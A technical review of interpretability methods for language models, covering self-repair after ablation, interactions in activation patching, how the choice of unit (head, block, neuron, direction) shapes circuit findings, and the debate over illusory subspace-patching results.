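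Zero ablation is the most likely to shrink the normalization factor because it puts nothing in place of the vector it removes. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, ablation shrank the factor on 100% of the tokens tested under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. For one head of GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the factor by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor at its value before ablation.

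On IOI, normalization explains much less. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed, ablating the Name Movers still increased the backup heads' ablation effects by about 80% as much as it did when the factors could vary.

### A trained function or a side effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout led GPT-2 small to develop backups. The Chinchilla model self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout could still add to the effect in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because backups seem to waste parameters in a network that never loses a layer in normal use. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that work without it, but they didn't test this.

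Repair through LayerNorm looks like a side effect, since it follows from the arithmetic of rescaling. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other self-repair may also be a side effect, and offer the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation. On this view, each layer refines a running prediction, and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do it also writes a signal to the residual stream that the job is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

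The backup heads in the IOI circuit fit this account. They copy names on some ordinary text, and they start copying names on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. By contrast, the network doesn't seem to compensate when previous-token or induction heads are ablated, though Rushing and Nanda call the evidence for this anecdotal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation mostly releases an opposition that was already present. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from the value on the actual statement (a dose of +1), through the midpoint (0), to the value on a matched statement with the opposite verdict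 (−1), and measured the contribution of 81 later directions at each step.

Of the 81 directions, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of them supported the verdict more as the main neurons supported it less. A backup component that switches on only after a loss would instead show a flat line followed by a rise. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two intermediate ones with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response checked.

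These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that all compensation is released opposition, because a part can counteract the dose without ever opposing the answer. The IOI backups already promoted the correct name before the ablation and promoted it more strongly afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues also chose candidate directions by their association with words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing directions may not hold elsewhere.

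The replacement value affects the amount of self-repair. Suppose that a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Mean ablation sets the output to about 2, which is 0 on the dose scale. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which is further towards "false" than the false statement. A later part that responds in proportion to the dose would change three times as much under zero ablation (from +1 to −2) as under mean ablation (from +1 to 0). In practice the difference would be smaller, because responses levelled off beyond −1.

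### Ablating parts together

Gong and colleagues look for backups without testing every subset. Starting from a set of heads known to matter, they measure each remaining head's ablation effect in the intact model and again with the known set removed, then rank the remaining heads by the increase. In the max example, h2's effect rises from 0 to 1 when h1 is removed.

With the three Name Movers ablated, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient-based score computed on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure fell to 40%, so its ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

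The method was less precise outside this circuit. Its scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. The researcher must also know the primary heads in advance, and ablation may have missed some of those heads too.

An interaction is the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. For the two heads in the max example it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and the Shapley value divides it equally between them. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching any set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. Individual scores therefore may not predict the joint effect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference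 by 3.68, less than ablating only the circuit's 26 heads did. With the circuit ablated, the other 118 heads on balance lowered the logit difference.

### Interactions within a single patch

Patching one component also involves an interaction, between that component and everything that reaches the output by another route. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it from four runs. If Y(rest, part) is the metric when the rest of the model and the part have the values shown,

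interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

and they show that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

For h1 in the max example, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Denoising gives an effect of 1, and noising gives 1 − 1 = 0. Redundant parts have negative interactions, and parts that depend on one another have positive ones. In GPT-2 small, the interaction was negative for Name Mover Head 9.9 and positive for S-Inhibition Head 8.6.

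The size of the interaction depends on how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything else, and how nonlinear the later computation is. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero however large these movements are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean values to their corrupted ones, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

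The choice of prompt pair affects how closely noising and denoising agree on the ranking of heads. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15, so noising and denoising gave almost unrelated rankings.

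### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair on IOI across six Pythia models. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They repeated the test with the main backup heads frozen at their clean outputs. A negative fall means the logit difference rose.

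| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired | Fall with backups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

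Ablation makes the retrieval heads look useless in the three smaller models and important in the three larger ones, although the heads' direct contributions were similar.

Part of the reason is copy suppression. In the smallest model, copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its size, so there is a lot of suppression to release. In the largest, they lower it by only 0.2. Freezing the backup heads in the largest model still increased the damage by 0.30 logits, but there are more of them. A single head supplied 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, while 34 heads together supplied that share in the 12-billion-parameter model.

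The figures in the table come from zero ablation, but Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, which damages the heads but leaves them active. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose unevenly with model size, from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. When they removed half of all attention heads, repair fell steadily with size only if the removed heads included unusually many of the top retrieval heads. All these tests used templated IOI prompts and one trained Pythia model of each size. Size is unlikely to be the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, over twice the share in the Pythia model of nearly the same size. The Chinchilla experiments ablated whole layers during factual recall and used resampled values, so the task,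 the unit or the replacement value could each explain some of the gap.

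## Layers, heads and neurons as the unit

The unit of analysis can determine whether a behaviour looks localized even when the model, the task and the replacement value stay the same. Suppose an MLP block raises the logit difference by 4.0, and each of its 100 neurons adds 0.04 to that total. If a researcher counts a part as important when removing it reduces the block's effect by more than 2%, the block as a whole is important but no single neuron is, because each supplies only 1%.

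| Unit | Number of parts | Effect of removing one | Parts above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block | 1 | 4.0 (100%) | 1 |
| Group of ten neurons | 10 | 0.4 (10%) | 10 |
| Neuron | 100 | 0.04 (1%) | 0 |
| Direction across the neurons | 1 | 4.0 (100%) | 1 |

Someone who ablates the block will conclude that it produces the whole behaviour, but if they ablate neurons one at a time, they will conclude that none of them matters. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would flag all 100 neurons and make the behaviour look distributed.

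The result in the last row is possible because each neuron adds its own output vector to the residual stream. These vectors can differ in most respects and still share a small component along one direction, which the final matrix converts into "Mary minus John". Removing the block's output along that direction removes all 4.0 and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

Ablating a large unit can also miss the effects of its parts. If one neuron adds 2 to the logit difference and another in the same block subtracts 2, ablating the block changes nothing, although ablating either neuron alone changes a lot.

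### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

The 100 neurons above share one job. Many real neurons show the reverse pattern, called polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a model keeps track of whether a text is in French (f) and whether it contains a date (g), and stores both in two neurons:

neuron 1 = f + g

neuron 2 = f − g

Later layers can recover f as half the sum of the two neurons and g as half their difference. On a French text without a date, f is 1 and g is 0, so both neurons output 1. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, the later layers recover 0.5 for f and −0.5 for g. The ablation removes half of the French signal and adds a false date signal. Neither neuron represents French alone, and ablating either one damages both functions.

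One reason for polysemanticity seems to be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Li and Subramani cite Elhage and colleagues (2022) for this observation. If a block with 8,000 neurons represents 20,000 features, some neurons must take part in several. A neuron with a large effect on one task may therefore have equally large effects on tasks that nobody tested. The same is true of larger units, since two tasks can depend on the same MLP block while using different features in it.

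### Parts of unequal size

Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons and can write to all 3,072 dimensions of the residual stream, while each head can write to a subspace of at most 128. If ablating a block causes a drop of 1.6 logits and ablating a head causes a drop of 0.4, the difference may reflect only how much of the network the researcher removed.

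Dividing by size does not fix this. The block's effect averages 0.0002 logits per neuron, which would look trivial even if a single neuron supplied all 1.6 logits. A more informative comparison is between a part and others of its own kind, or between a set of parts and a random set with the same number of heads and blocks.

Blocks tend to be overrepresented in rankings that mix them with heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of the circuits that Li and Subramani found. In Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version, the circuits they found with EAP-IG were 93.5% and 98.5% blocks, respectively.

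### Circuits of components and circuits of neurons

Li and Subramani tested how the choice between components and neurons changes what a circuit tells us about a task. They used five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They built each circuit as follows:

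1. On each of 1,000 prompts, score every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and keep the top 10%. The units are either heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) or MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208).
2. Define the task's circuit as the units that make the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.
3. Compute reuse, the average share of a prompt's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's list has 24 components and 21 of them are in the circuit, reuse on that prompt is 87.5%.

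They then zero-ablated the circuits on 200 new prompts per task and computed two quantities:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

The random set comes from outside the circuit and matches its size and mix of heads and blocks. Comparing against it corrects for the damage that removing that much of any network would do.

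| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in points, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in points, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

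Mostly the same components matter across prompts, but ablating another task's component circuit harms a task about as much as ablating its own. Ablating a neuron circuit harms its own task far more than other tasks, but very few of the neurons that matter on one prompt belong to the circuit shared across prompts. Depending on the unit, a researcher could describe the same behaviour as stable or unstable, and as separate from other behaviours or entangled with them.

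Mean ablation, using averages over the task's corrupted prompts, gives results close to those of zero ablation here, unlike in the Gemma induction study. The specificity of neuron circuits therefore doesn't seem to be caused by zero ablation.

Some of the overlap between component circuits follows from the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 of them, and its top 10% of components contains about 24. If MLP blocks outrank attention heads, two tasks whose circuits each consist of 24 blocks must share at least 22. Ablating either circuit removes nearly all of the model's MLP computation, which would harm almost any task. The random control is also weak here, because only two blocks remain outside the circuit to draw from.

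Counting does not fully explain this, because the specificity gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose lists have room for many heads. Li and Subramani also built stricter circuits, whose members made the top 10% on every prompt, and ablated the components that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's. This harmed other tasks about as much as the components' own task, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

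In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. Earlier work had claimed that shared components reveal a shared algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap alone can't show that two tasks use the same algorithm.

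The attribution method affected the component circuits more than the task did. The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of units in both divided by the number in either, so two circuits of 24 components that share 12 have an overlap of 12/36, or 0.33. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the component level and 0.16 at the neuron level, while the EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The contrast between components and neurons holds under both methods, but which components are listed as doing addition depends heavily on the scoring method.

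The neuron circuits contain no attention heads, so they are not finer-grained versions of the component circuits. This probably explains why ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change IOI accuracy, since the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists of heads. Low reuse could mean that the models use different neurons on different prompts, or that the scores are too noisy to pick out the same ones. Larger circuits were less specific, and the gap under EAP-IG shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points when the circuits grew from the top 10% to the top 30% of neurons. The study did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks with several steps.

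### Claims that a few neurons carry a capability

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make a larger claim about neurons. They used attribution patching to score the MLP neurons of six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they replaced the activations of the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons with the values from an altered version of the problem, then measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

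| Domain | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The averages over all pairs of tasks were 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains, and mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop separate systems for the four domains, much as the human brain does. The same analysis of GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't separate those three from one another. This is some evidence that the groups reflect more than shared vocabulary.

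The average of 25.9 points makes the effect look more uniform than it is. Twenty of the 46 tasks are formal, so formal tasks account for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain, and nine of those tasks are arithmetic in different formats. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points. The top neurons of two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The results are stronger evidence that related tasks tend to share neurons than that a domain such as social reasoning has a fixed set of neurons. Because the ranking is for a whole task, it doesn't show whether the same neurons matter on each problem, a test that the neuron circuits of Li and Subramani failed.

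Neurons may recur more reliably when the behaviour is narrower. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did not start from tasks at all. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron by the size of its activation times the gradient, which is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They then looked for groups of neurons that made the top five of their layers on the same prompts unusually often. On new prompts, a group had to pass three tests in some set of layers:

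- Removing the group changes the prediction (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all of them except the group leaves the prediction nearly intact (at most 0.2).

In the last two tests they always kept a few neurons that rank highly on more than 20% of all prompts.

One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On random prompts that end in "an", removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping the six and four that are always active, gave 0.053. Removing the six as well gave 3.15, which is less than removing the six alone. Similarly, ablating all the heads of GPT-2 small hurt IOI performance less than ablating only the circuit's 26.

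Testing these neurons one at a time would have missed all of them. The table shows the average KL divergence on 100 prompts where the group passed the tests, with the other MLP neurons in the six layers already off, except the always-active ones.

| Neurons removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest (in layer 14) and one in layer 5 | 0.65 |
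| Those two and one in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Each neuron in the 100-neuron example fails the test because its share is small, whereas a neuron here fails because the others can compensate for its removal. Keeping only the strongest of the six neurons lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Not every group is redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

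Groups of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On 3.3% of prompts, a single group passed in a set of at least 12 layers. A group passes if it accounts for what the MLP neurons in those layers contribute, while attention and all other layers keep working. Shilov and colleagues note that the other 90% of prompts may rely on computations that don't fit in a few neurons or on groups their method missed. They tested only the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a group that works across several positions.

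Some claims involve far fewer neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons makes a model with 72 billion parameters collapse, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The three are out of "over 1.1 billion", but a model of that size has only a few million MLP neurons, so the study must define a neuron more broadly. Masking such neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters also ruined performance on all seven benchmark tasks. These neurons were necessary for everything the models were tested on, so the result doesn't show that language ability is located in them.

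Percentages can make a set sound smaller than it is. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) repeats a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied logic gates) that 5% of neurons account for 90% of a model's safety performance. In a model the size of Qwen3-4B, 5% would be about 17,500 MLP neurons. Whether this counts as localized depends on how much of the safety performance a random 5% would account for and on what else the selected neurons do.

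### Windows of layers

A unit can also be larger than one layer. In the causal tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL, researchers restored several adjacent MLP layers at once and plotted the result at the middle layer of the window. With a window of five, the score at layer 4 comes from restoring layers 2 to 6 together. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with patching each layer in the window separately and adding up the effects. The two scores would be equal if the layers' contributions were additive.

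Across window sizes, metrics and corruption methods, the joint patch typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum did. With the original work's settings, noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint patch's peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum's for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons, which they describe as speculation:

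- Patching one layer leaves its neighbours reading the corrupted stream and writing wrong information into it. Patching the window also overwrites what the neighbours write.
- The layers in a window may perform a step together that none can perform alone, such as a large boost to the right answer.

A nonlinear metric can add to the excess. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the corrupted logit difference is −3, and restoring any one of five layers raises it by 1. Restoring one layer raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.12, a gain of about 0.07, and five such gains sum to 0.36. Restoring all five layers together raises the probability to 0.88, a gain of 0.83. The comparison also covered logit difference, so the nonlinearity is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

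Patching a window of layers instead of a single layer makes a peak wider as well as higher. If only layer 16 mattered, every five-layer window that includes it would show the effect, and the map would have a plateau from layer 14 to layer 18. A peak found with windows therefore supports a claim about the whole window, not about the layer at its centre, and a ten-layer window covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

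### Coarse units or fine ones

The main argument for coarse units is that testing them misses fewer effects. A block test detects 100 small contributions that add up, and it still detects an effect when neurons inside the block can replace one another. Coarse units also recur across prompts, at least in the models that Li and Subramani tested, and there are few enough of them to patch each one directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients.

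A cut-off that works for heads can give a long and meaningless list of neurons, because models have many more neurons than heads. If effects were pure noise with a normal distribution, the two-standard-deviation rule that Zhang and Nanda used would flag about 7 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but about 16,000 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B.

The main argument for fine units is that they are more specific, and targeted edits require specificity. Neuron circuits separated the tasks far better than component circuits did, and a very small group of neurons can account for a narrow behaviour in several layers, as with the neurons for "an". Shilov and colleagues cite 2026 work by Nick Cammarata as a motivation. He argues that many neurons that look polysemantic actually respond to families of related patterns. If he is right, neurons are a better unit than the example with French and dates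 suggests.

Coarse results may also describe the model accurately. Li and Subramani point out that the low specificity of these results is a failure only if tasks should have separate circuits. Training may instead tend to produce general-purpose components that many tasks use. If so, a component circuit that serves six tasks is a real finding about all six.

Researchers can learn more by ablating groups of several sizes than from any single test. In the 100-neuron example, removing half of the neurons has an effect of 2.0 and removing a quarter has an effect of 1.0, so the effect is proportional to group size. If one neuron were responsible for the whole effect, removing a random half would have an effect of either 4.0 or zero. If six neurons could replace one another, removing small groups would have almost no effect, and the damage would climb steeply as the groups grew larger. Ablating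 single neurons shows no effect in either the proportional case or the redundant one, so only larger groups distinguish them.

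## Directions and learned features as the unit

In the 100-neuron example, no single neuron mattered, but one direction across all of them carried the whole effect. Neurons are only one set of axes for describing an activation, and a network need not represent each quantity along its own axis, so a direction is a natural unit for a quantity spread across many neurons. But a layer of 3,072 neurons has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method for choosing one, and that method can itself create the effect they find.

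### Patching along a direction

Let v be a vector of length 1. The dot product v·h gives the value of an activation h along v. To patch along v from another input, whose activation is h′, a researcher computes

patched activation = h + v(v·h′ − v·h)

Patching a direction, given by a unit vector v, replaces the activation's component along v with v·h′, where h′ is the activation on another input, and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Using zero or an average in place of v·h′ ablates the direction.

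Such an ablation can separate two functions that share neurons. In the network whose two neurons output f + g and f − g, where f stands for French and g for dates, the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 responds only to f. On a French text with a date, f = g = 1, so h is (2, 0) and v·h is √2. Subtracting √2v from h leaves (1, −1), from which later layers recover f = 0 and g = 1, so the ablation removes only the French signal.

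### Learning the direction

In that example the direction follows from the formulas, but in a trained network someone has to find it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from the effect of the patch:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, and pick one of its intermediate variables.
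2. For pairs of inputs, work out what the algorithm would answer on the first if that variable took its value from the second.
3. Rotate the network's activation with a learned matrix, overwrite one or more of the new coordinates with the second input's values, and rotate back.
4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible.

With a single coordinate, step 3 is the formula above. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

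Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a small network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. To change x₁ from 0 to 1, we might patch h₁ from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1). The hidden units become 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network wrongly answers "false". The value along the direction (0.94, 0.34) equals x₁ on every input, up to rounding. Patching along this direction instead gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network answers "true". A researcher who tested only single units would conclude that the network doesn't represent x₁ separately.

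Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of symbols were alike, meaning that both contained identical symbols or both contained different ones. DAS found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an interchange accuracy of 100%. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. In that model, however, what looked like a representation of the relation between the two words turned out to be made up of a representation of each word, so the perfect score did not establish what the directions represented.

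DAS requires the researcher to find the right number of dimensions by trial. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that number too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates set aside for activity that has no effect on the behaviour.

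### A direction that works without carrying the signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can have the intended effect even when the network does not use that direction. Their example network has one input x, three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is 0 on every input, so h₃ carries the signal. The table shows the results of running the network on x = 1 and patching in values from x′ = 5.

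| Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching h₁ and h₂, separately or together, has no effect on the output, but patching along a direction that combines them has the same effect as patching h₃. The value along that direction is 1/√2 for the first input and 5/√2 for the second, and the difference of 4/√2 comes entirely from h₁. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The output doesn't depend on h₁ but includes h₂ doubled, so it rises from 1 to 5. For any first input x and second input x′, the output becomes 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

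Makelov and colleagues name the two ingredients:

- A disconnected direction has no effect on the output at any value. It can still differ between inputs, as h₁ does.
- A dormant direction hardly affects the output at the values that real inputs give it, but would affect it at other values. In the example it is h₂.

The disconnected direction supplies a difference between the inputs, and the dormant direction passes that difference to the output. Neither changes the output by itself, so a search for the direction with the largest effect will tend to combine them.

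MLP blocks offer plenty of disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, a matrix converts the block's 3,072 neuron activations into a vector of 768 numbers to add to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything downstream. These dimensions form the matrix's nullspace, and the remaining dimensions form its rowspace. Any direction v splits into a disconnected part in the nullspace and a connected part in the rowspace, which makes three tests possible:

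- Patch along the connected part alone. If the direction is faithful to the network's computation, most of the effect should survive.
- Compare how strongly the two parts vary between prompts. If the disconnected part separates the two kinds of prompt much better than the connected part does, the difference between prompts comes from activity that the network ignores.
- Patch the whole component. Under the illusion, its effect is small, because real activations leave the dormant part nearly unchanged.

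### The direction in GPT-2 small's MLP block

Makelov and colleagues ran these tests on IOI. The S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Movers a signal to avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence. This signal has only two values, so a single direction could carry it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for such a direction at the last token, among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block and in the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP block.

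The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the two names. The score was the share of the logit difference that the patch removed, 1 − (patched difference / original difference). A score above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average after patching, and a score below zero means that the patch increased the average difference in favor of the right name.

| Patch | Logit difference removed | Switches to the wrong name |
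|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

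Copying one direction of the MLP block removes nearly half of the model's preference, whereas copying the entire block slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect disappears without the disconnected part, although that part has no effect alone. This is the pattern of the toy network. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so for the residual direction "connected" means the dimensions that the Name Movers use to decide where to attend.)

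Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, so memorised prompts do not explain the MLP result. The same problem appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, so patching too few dimensions does not explain it either. In the most telling control, they replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices, so that the block had learned nothing about the order of names, and still found a direction in its neurons with an even stronger effect than before.

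The residual direction passed the tests. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition Heads also write to it. The residual stream is a safer place to search than an MLP block because everything that reaches the last token from earlier layers must pass through the residual stream, while the real signal can bypass an MLP block.

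Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an MLP block lies between a component that writes a signal and another that reads it. A search that trained one direction per layer could therefore find the same variable in every intervening block, each time in one dimension out of thousands. The behaviour would then falsely appear both sharply localized within each layer and spread across layers.

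Makelov et al. (2023) found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model complete a sentence about one landmark with another's location. They also showed that for layers 20 to 35, ROME, which edits facts through a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix, is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. That intervention depended almost entirely on the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on the MLP's output, so an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

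### The objection that nothing here is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in many directions that don't affect later layers, so a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They would count the MLP direction as a discovery about the network's geometry if the evidence for it were good.

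They support this by applying the first test to h₃, the unit that does carry the signal in the toy network. The output weights on the hidden units are (0, 2, 1), and the component of (0, 0, 1) along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this component alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. h₃ loses 80% of its effect, so it counts as an illusion too by this test.

The calculation uses a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that assumes length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the same vector moves the output all the way to 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the parts, and say that this strengthens their objection, but the arithmetic shows that it weakens it. Even with rescaling, the test cannot separate a faithful direction from an illusory one in the toy network, because the output depends on only one direction. The connected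 part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies on the same line, so it also moves the output to 5. This is less of a problem in GPT-2 small, where the block writes to 768 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues concede something similar. If we rotate the axes of the toy network's hidden layer, (1, 1, 0)/√2 can play the role of h₃. A rotation that did this for the MLP direction in GPT-2 small would have to mix the block's neurons with the residual stream. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the boundaries between components reflect real divisions in the computation. Makelov and colleagues think they do, because heads and MLP blocks tend to have different functions.

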